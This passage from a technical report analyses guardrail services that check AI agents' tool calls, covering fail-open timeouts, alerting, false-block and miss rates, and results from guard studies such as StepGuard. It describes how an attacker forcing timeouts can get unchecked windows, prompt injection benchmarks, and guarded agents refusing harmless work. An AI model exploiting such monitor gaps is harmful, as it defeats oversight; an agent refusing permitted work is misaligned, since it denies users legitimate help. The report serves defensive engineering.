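A *circuit breaker* is software that stops calling a service after repeated failures. For example, after five failures in a row, it might skip the service for 30 seconds and then send one trial request. If the trial succeeds, normal checks resume. In the Portkey example above, a circuit breaker would save most of the extra minute per task.

While the breaker pauses calls to the service, whether tools may run still depends on whether the system fails open or closed. If it fails closed, the breaker refuses calls faster. If it fails open, the breaker skips checks that might have succeeded, because the service could recover one second into the 30-second pause. An attacker who can cause five timeouts would also get 30 seconds without any checks. A breaker is therefore safer in a system that fails closed or has a second way to check the call.

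The guides to LiteLLM's guardrail interface, Portkey's webhooks and Grafana's guards don't describe a circuit breaker. A customer who wants one would have to build it, probably in a small relay between the calling system and the provider.

The same relay could contact a second provider when the first one fails. If each provider fails once in 1,000 checks and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. But two providers that run in the same cloud region can fail at the same time. In Copilot Studio, both attempts would also have to fit within one second, for example 500 milliseconds for the first provider, 350 for the second and the rest for the network. The customer would have to let both companies receive its conversations. If the relay itself fails, neither provider can be reached.

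A local rule engine is a simpler backup, since it doesn't depend on another company. Until the main service returns, it could at least refuse any email to an unapproved domain.

### Alerts on skipped checks

A system that fails open needs a record of every skipped check, because nothing else shows that a check is missing. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, warns in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal response from Google's platform doesn't prove that Model Armor screened it. It advises customers to log skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

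LiteLLM logs an entry at the "critical" level each time it lets a request through after an error, with identifiers that link the entry to the call. Grafana lists metrics for its guards' request rates, delays and verdicts. But those metrics can't include requests that never reach Grafana's service, so the customer's application probably has to count skipped checks itself.

A drop in the number of blocks is a poor warning sign of an attack that forces timeouts. Suppose a service normally blocks 20 of 1,000 calls an hour, and an attacker then forces 50 malicious calls to time out. The service still blocks 20 calls, and only the error count rises. Penserai therefore treats errors as the main security signal and suggests an alert when they exceed 0.1 per second, averaged over five minutes.

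That threshold amounts to 30 errors in five minutes. If a company's agents make only 20 checks in that time, all of them could fail without triggering the alert. A company with little traffic should base the alert on the share of checks that fail instead.

If a provider is down while Copilot Studio is set to fail open, *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting* recommends immediately switching to "block" or taking the agent offline, which it estimates takes five minutes. It advises staff to save the settings and logs before they change anything, because a repair can destroy evidence. Afterwards, they should check what the agents did during the outage for actions that the service would have blocked. This review has to happen soon, because Defender's searchable event records last only 30 days by default.

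Regular test calls can reveal failures that the counters miss, but the right test depends on whether the system fails open or closed. If it fails open, the test should be a forbidden call to a harmless target, such as an email to a test mailbox at an unapproved domain, because it will go through when the check isn't working. If the system fails closed, it would block that email whether or not the check is working, so the test should be a call that the service ought to allow.

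## When the verdict is wrong

A service can answer every check within the time limit and still be wrong. The timeouts, retries and alerts in the previous section don't detect this, because a wrong verdict has the same format as a right one. If the service allows John Doe's email with the hidden copy, the log shows a normal approval.

The calculations below use the false-block rate of 3.6 percent and the miss rate of 4.7 percent that Pal and colleagues measured for Uber's guardrail with its revised list. These rates come from a benchmark of messages rather than tool calls, so the calculations are only illustrative.

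### How wrong blocks add up over a task

The formula for slow checks also applies to wrong blocks. If the false-block rate is 3.6 percent and the errors are independent, a legitimate task with ten checks has a 1 − 0.964^10, or about 31 percent, chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

| Checks in the task | False-block rate 3.6% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% | 2% |
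| 10 | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 52% | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 84% | 39% | 22% |

To keep wrong blocks out of 99 percent of 20-check tasks, the service could block only about one legitimate call in 2,000.

If a system ends the run after a block, as Copilot Studio probably does, all of these tasks fail. An agent that can continue may find another way to finish. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the guarded agent refused too much in 58 of 300 cases (19.3 percent). The share of harmless work it completed fell by less, from 49.0 to 42.0 percent. That drop was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so the true loss could be large.

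### Why errors cluster

Checks within one task share the same user, tools and history, so whatever causes one wrong verdict is likely to cause more. *StepGuard*, a paper on a guard model that judges single steps, examined 307 of the model's wrong flags and found that 43.6 percent were harmless uses of sensitive tools. An agent that makes ten legitimate payments would give such a guard ten chances to make this mistake. Hong and colleagues attribute most wrong flags in their tests to security-related words, such as "webshell" (a program that gives remote control of a web server). If an engineer uses that word in the opening request, it will appear in every check that includes the full history.

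If the errors were completely linked, so that the service wrongly blocked either every call in a task or none, it would stop only 3.6 percent of legitimate tasks, regardless of their length. The real share for tasks with ten checks is probably between 3.6 and 31 percent. But clustered errors repeatedly affect the same kinds of work, so a payments team might find its agent useless even though the company's average error rate looks fine.

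Clustering also makes misses more dangerous. Suppose an attack takes three steps, each of which the service should block. The service would miss all three in about 0.01 percent of attacks if its errors were independent, but in 4.7 percent if they were completely linked. Hong and colleagues found that most misses involved risks that emerge only from the connection between steps. A later check may overlook such a risk for the same reason an earlier one did.

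An operator can avoid assuming independence by measuring the false alarm rate over whole tasks. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) count a safe task as a false alarm if any step triggers the guard. To set one of their thresholds, they run the guard on safe tasks, record each task's highest risk score and choose a threshold that only a small share of those scores reach. With 100 safe tasks and a target of 5 percent, the threshold would be the 96th-lowest score, which five tasks reach.

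This works only if the later tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold. With the same thresholds, the guard raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of safe tasks when tested on new tasks from the same benchmark, but in 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 percent on three other benchmarks. Even the 3.7 percent is uncertain, because it is probably one false alarm in 27 safe tasks: all the false-alarm rates reported for that benchmark are multiples of 1/27. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from the system that will use the guard.

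### How many blocks are right

Most agents probably make far more legitimate calls than forbidden ones, so even a low false-block rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a violation. Out of a million calls, the service would decide as follows:

| | Violations | Legitimate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 953 | 35,964 |
| Allowed | 47 | 963,036 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

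The service makes 36,917 blocks, of which 953 are right, or about one in 39. In general, the share of blocks that are right is

*v*(1 − *m*) / (*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*)

where *v* is the share of calls that are violations, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-block rate.

Catching more violations would hardly change this. Even with a miss rate of zero, only one block in 37 would be correct. Reducing the false-block rate to 0.5 percent would make about one in six correct.

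| Violations among all calls | Right blocks at a false-block rate of 3.6% | Right blocks at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 75% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

Benchmarks usually contain many more violations than real traffic, which makes a guard's alerts look more reliable than they would be in use. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on misbehaving agents, tested a language model that caught 95.4 percent of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of proper behaviour. Misbehaviour made up 8.1 percent of the test set, a share *StepShield* treats as realistic, so about 60 percent of the alerts were correct. If violations were one in 1,000, about one in 60 of the same model's alerts would be correct.

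One remedy is to check only the actions that matter most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that this raises the share of attacks among the cases checked. If all the violations above are among the 200,000 calls that change something, a service that checks only those calls wrongly blocks about 7,200 instead of 36,000, and about one block in nine is right. The paper adds that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the burden of an interruption and the harm it prevents. More false alarms can be justified when the interruption is a phone call to the customer before a large transfer than when it is a block on a routine action.

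### StepGuard's training and results

The StepGuard researchers, from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities, published their model in August 2026. Unsafe tool calls are too rare in real use to provide enough training examples, so they had a language model write artificial ones:

1. The language model plans a task with one action that is the first unsafe step, then simulates the agent and its tools as they carry it out.
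2. It keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, the agent recognises the risk and finishes the task safely.
3. It writes a separate, harmless task that uses the same tools.
4. A rule-based program and a language model discard flawed groups of examples. In one batch, 1,630 of 5,250 groups passed.

A group of examples based on John Doe's email could include three that start with the same conversation and address lookup. One would end with the email with the hidden copy, another with a refusal, and the third with an email to John Doe alone. In a fourth example, the user would ask for a BCC. The email tool appears in both safe and unsafe examples, so its name alone isn't enough to determine the right answer.

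A small Qwen model trained on 3,000 such examples judged 91.1 percent of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3 percent of safe ones. A second stage of training used 4,000 more examples, and the model produced eight answers to each. An answer earned half the reward for the right verdict and the other half if it also named the right kind of risk. The training software gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, had the lower accuracy at that point. Accuracy rose to 78.4 percent on safe cases but fell to 86.4 percent on unsafe ones.

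The final model still flagged more than a fifth of the safe cases in these tests. Many test cases are deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower. The researchers also inspected 100 records from a separate NVIDIA collection by hand. The model correctly judged 38 of the 50 safe records and 44 of the 50 unsafe ones. Half of the safe records contained an attack that had led to no unsafe action.

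#### Guarding a running agent

The researchers then placed StepGuard and other guards in front of the tool calls of an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They tested the agent on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and on AgentHarm, which includes both openly malicious requests and harmless tasks. The first three rows below measure harm, so lower is better. The AgentHarm row there gives a score for malicious actions, not a success rate. The last three rows give the share of harmless work completed.

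| Measure | No guard | StepGuard | TS-Guard, the model from *ToolSafe* | ShieldAgent-THU | Qwen3-4B without guard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 18.1 | 12.3 |
| Successful attacks, AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| Malicious actions, AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Work completed, AgentDojo | 89.7 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 93.0 |
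| Work completed, AgentDyn | 73.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Work completed, AgentHarm | 70.9 | 52.8 | 58.4 | 18.7 | 67.3 |

StepGuard stopped the most prompt injection attacks of the four guards. Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it reduced successful attacks by 77.3 percent and lowered task completion by only 2.8 points. But the loss was 6.6 points on AgentDyn alone, where the tasks are longer and some third-party instructions are legitimate.

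On AgentHarm, the agent completed about a quarter less of the harmless work with StepGuard than without it. ShieldAgent-THU reduced malicious actions further, but with it the agent completed only 18.7 percent of the harmless work. A customer who compared the two guards only by attacks stopped would choose ShieldAgent-THU, even though it makes the agent almost unusable.

A guardrail can be less accurate against attackers who adapt to it than on a fixed test set, and the StepGuard paper includes no tests against such attackers.

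#### What StepGuard costs in time

StepGuard took 599.9 milliseconds per check on AgentDojo, compared with 916.3 for TS-Guard and 896.3 for ShieldAgent-THU. Its output averaged 195.5 tokens, including a written analysis before the verdict. With 4.22 checks per task, it added 2.53 seconds, or 7.24 percent of the total task time.

The share is small partly because the tasks took about 35 seconds. The researchers ran the model themselves, so a customer of an outside provider would also have network delay. Within Copilot Studio's one-second limit, an average check would leave 0.4 seconds for the network and any queue. *StepGuard* doesn't report percentiles, so we can't tell how often a check would take longer than average.

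### Guardrails that ask for a correction

A wrong objection does less damage if the agent can answer it. The benchmark paper *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested guardrails that first ask the agent to correct a tool call and block it only if that fails. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents.

It contains 580 scenarios in customer service, email, calendars, finance, business intelligence and internal knowledge. Each one specifies the user's request, simulated tool results and the correct sequence of tool calls. In 182 scenarios, the tool results contain a deliberate problem, such as error messages, missing data, several matching records or injected instructions. In one, a customer asks for all recent orders, and the tool reports five orders but returns only three. The agent should report the gap and not invent the other two.

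In tests of six models on three agent platforms, the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara, scored 74.8 out of 100. No model scored above 62 on calendar tasks. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

In about half or more of their failures, most of the stronger models left out a tool call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max more often repeated calls or chose the wrong tool. Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3 on scenarios with one round of tool calls to 51.2 on those with seven. Many of these failures are ordinary mistakes, which a guardrail trained only to recognise attacks is not designed to stop.

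The three guardrails divide the work as follows:

- **Argument validation** checks that the call has the required values and that they make sense in context.
- **Tool coverage** looks for a necessary call that the agent has skipped.
- **Relevance and cost** looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

Each guardrail can pass the call, block it or return feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id". If the agent gets feedback, it revises its plan and has up to two retries before the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

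On LlamaIndex, one of the platforms, Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios and passed 429 without guardrails. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 but failed 2 of the 429. Naik and colleagues report these as a recovery rate of 19.9 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Across the six models, the guardrails raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while safety instructions in the prompt changed them by −0.3 to +5.5 points.

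The 0.5 percent isn't comparable with the false-block rates above, because it covers whole scenarios and leaves out any wrong objection that the agent overcame. Chance may also explain some changes in both directions, because agents behave differently from run to run and the comparison doesn't include a second run without guardrails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results. People agreed with its judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but the guardrails may still have benefited from being judged by the same model's standard of correctness.

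### How operators find and reduce errors

#### Trial periods

Before a service starts blocking calls, an operator can have it log verdicts without enforcing them. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense*, a guide to its checks on tool calls, recommends starting in "Detect" mode, reviewing the detections and adjusting the policy before switching to "Enforce", which needs no code changes. Datadog, a monitoring company, offers a similar "monitor mode" for its guardrail. Uber also ran its guardrail in a "shadow mode", and Pal and colleagues used the results to add legitimate requests missing from the original list.

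Runlayer sells a product called AgentGuard, which has the same name as the paper on coding agents. Its guide, *AgentGuard*, advises customers to start in "Alert" mode, review the flagged sessions and then turn on blocking for high-risk teams or agents first. A separate setting makes one blocked call deny every later tool call in the session. Runlayer advises customers to finish tuning before using this setting, because a single wrong block would leave the agent without tools.

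During a trial, the task continues after a flag, so the log shows every flag the task would have received. The operator should count the tasks with at least one wrong flag, because that number already accounts for clustering. Real attacks also continue after a flag, so other protections have to stay in place.

A short trial can miss a false-block rate that is high enough to disrupt agents. If reviewers find no wrong flags in 1,000 independent legitimate calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 6 percent of tasks with 20 checks would be wrongly blocked at least once. Lakera states that its customers typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5 percent after calibration, but it publishes no supporting data. A customer would need to review several thousand calls to confirm that figure.

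#### Reviewing blocks and looking for misses

Reviewers need to know what the agent tried to do and why the service flagged it. UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails*, documentation from a maker of automation software, describes a trace that records the type of detection, its severity, where it occurred and the action taken. An operator can then group wrong blocks by cause and may find, for example, that fifty of them come from one rule that doesn't recognise the company lawyer's address. Lakera asks customers to report wrong blocks so that it can calibrate its models.

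Reviewing blocks reveals nothing about misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that judge the work of transaction agents, warns that a judge that flags almost nothing may simply be failing to detect the problems. It discusses a standard correction, which in this report's terms is

*v* = (*b* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

where *b* is the share of calls that the service blocks. In the million-call example, *b* is 3.69 percent, and the formula correctly gives violations as 0.1 percent of calls. But if the operator believed that the false-block rate was 3.5 percent instead of 3.6, the estimate would double. At 3.7 percent, it would be negative. When violations are rare, a tiny error in the false-block rate makes the result useless.

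Reviewing a random sample of allowed calls doesn't help much either, since only one in about 20,000 is a violation in that example. Operators can instead have people review allowed calls to the riskiest tools, and add test calls they know are violations.

#### Separate policies for each agent

An agent that only looks up orders has no reason to send email, while a sales agent may send hundreds a day. With Lakera, an operator can list the tools the order-lookup agent may use, and the service flags any other tool without having to judge the content. Uber has a separate description of each agent's job, with lists of what is allowed and forbidden. Pal and colleagues remove overlaps between these lists because conflicting entries make the model less certain.

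The false-alarm rates in *DreamGuard* vary, which is another reason to measure them on each agent's own traffic. Some products limit how far customers can adjust the guardrail for each agent. Runlayer's session monitoring, for example, has one configuration for all agents, although customers can adjust Runlayer's checks on individual calls for each connection.

#### Exemptions

If Lakera keeps flagging a harmless tool, an operator can exempt that tool's definition, as described earlier, and keep the check on for every other tool. The exemption applies to one policy and ends when someone edits the tool's description, so a supplier can't add hostile instructions there and keep the exemption. Editing the tool's parameters doesn't end it. Lakera's API doesn't list exempted tools in the policies it returns, so an operator who audits policies through the API needs a separate record of who approved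 each exemption and which definition they reviewed.

#### Retesting after a model change

A provider can change its model without the customer changing anything. In its autumn 2025 release, Lakera announced a new model that it said produced 60 percent fewer false positives overall. A model that is better on average can still give worse results for a particular agent.

Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of error. The StepGuard researchers compared two versions of their model that differed only in how the second training stage weighted safe and unsafe cases:

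| Version | Overall accuracy | Safe cases wrongly flagged | Unsafe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.5% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Fixed extra weight on safe cases | 81.8% | 14.6% | 22.5% |

If a provider replaced the first version with the second, it could truthfully announce slightly better accuracy and far fewer false alarms, but the service would miss almost twice as many unsafe cases.

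An operator can test each change to the guardrail on a saved set of past calls with reviewed answers, including wrong blocks, known misses and ordinary work from each agent. The operator then compares the false-block rate and the miss rate separately with the earlier results. If the provider lets customers delay an update, the new version can first log its verdicts while the old one continues to enforce. Otherwise, the operator can run the saved set on a schedule, because the provider may not announce every change.
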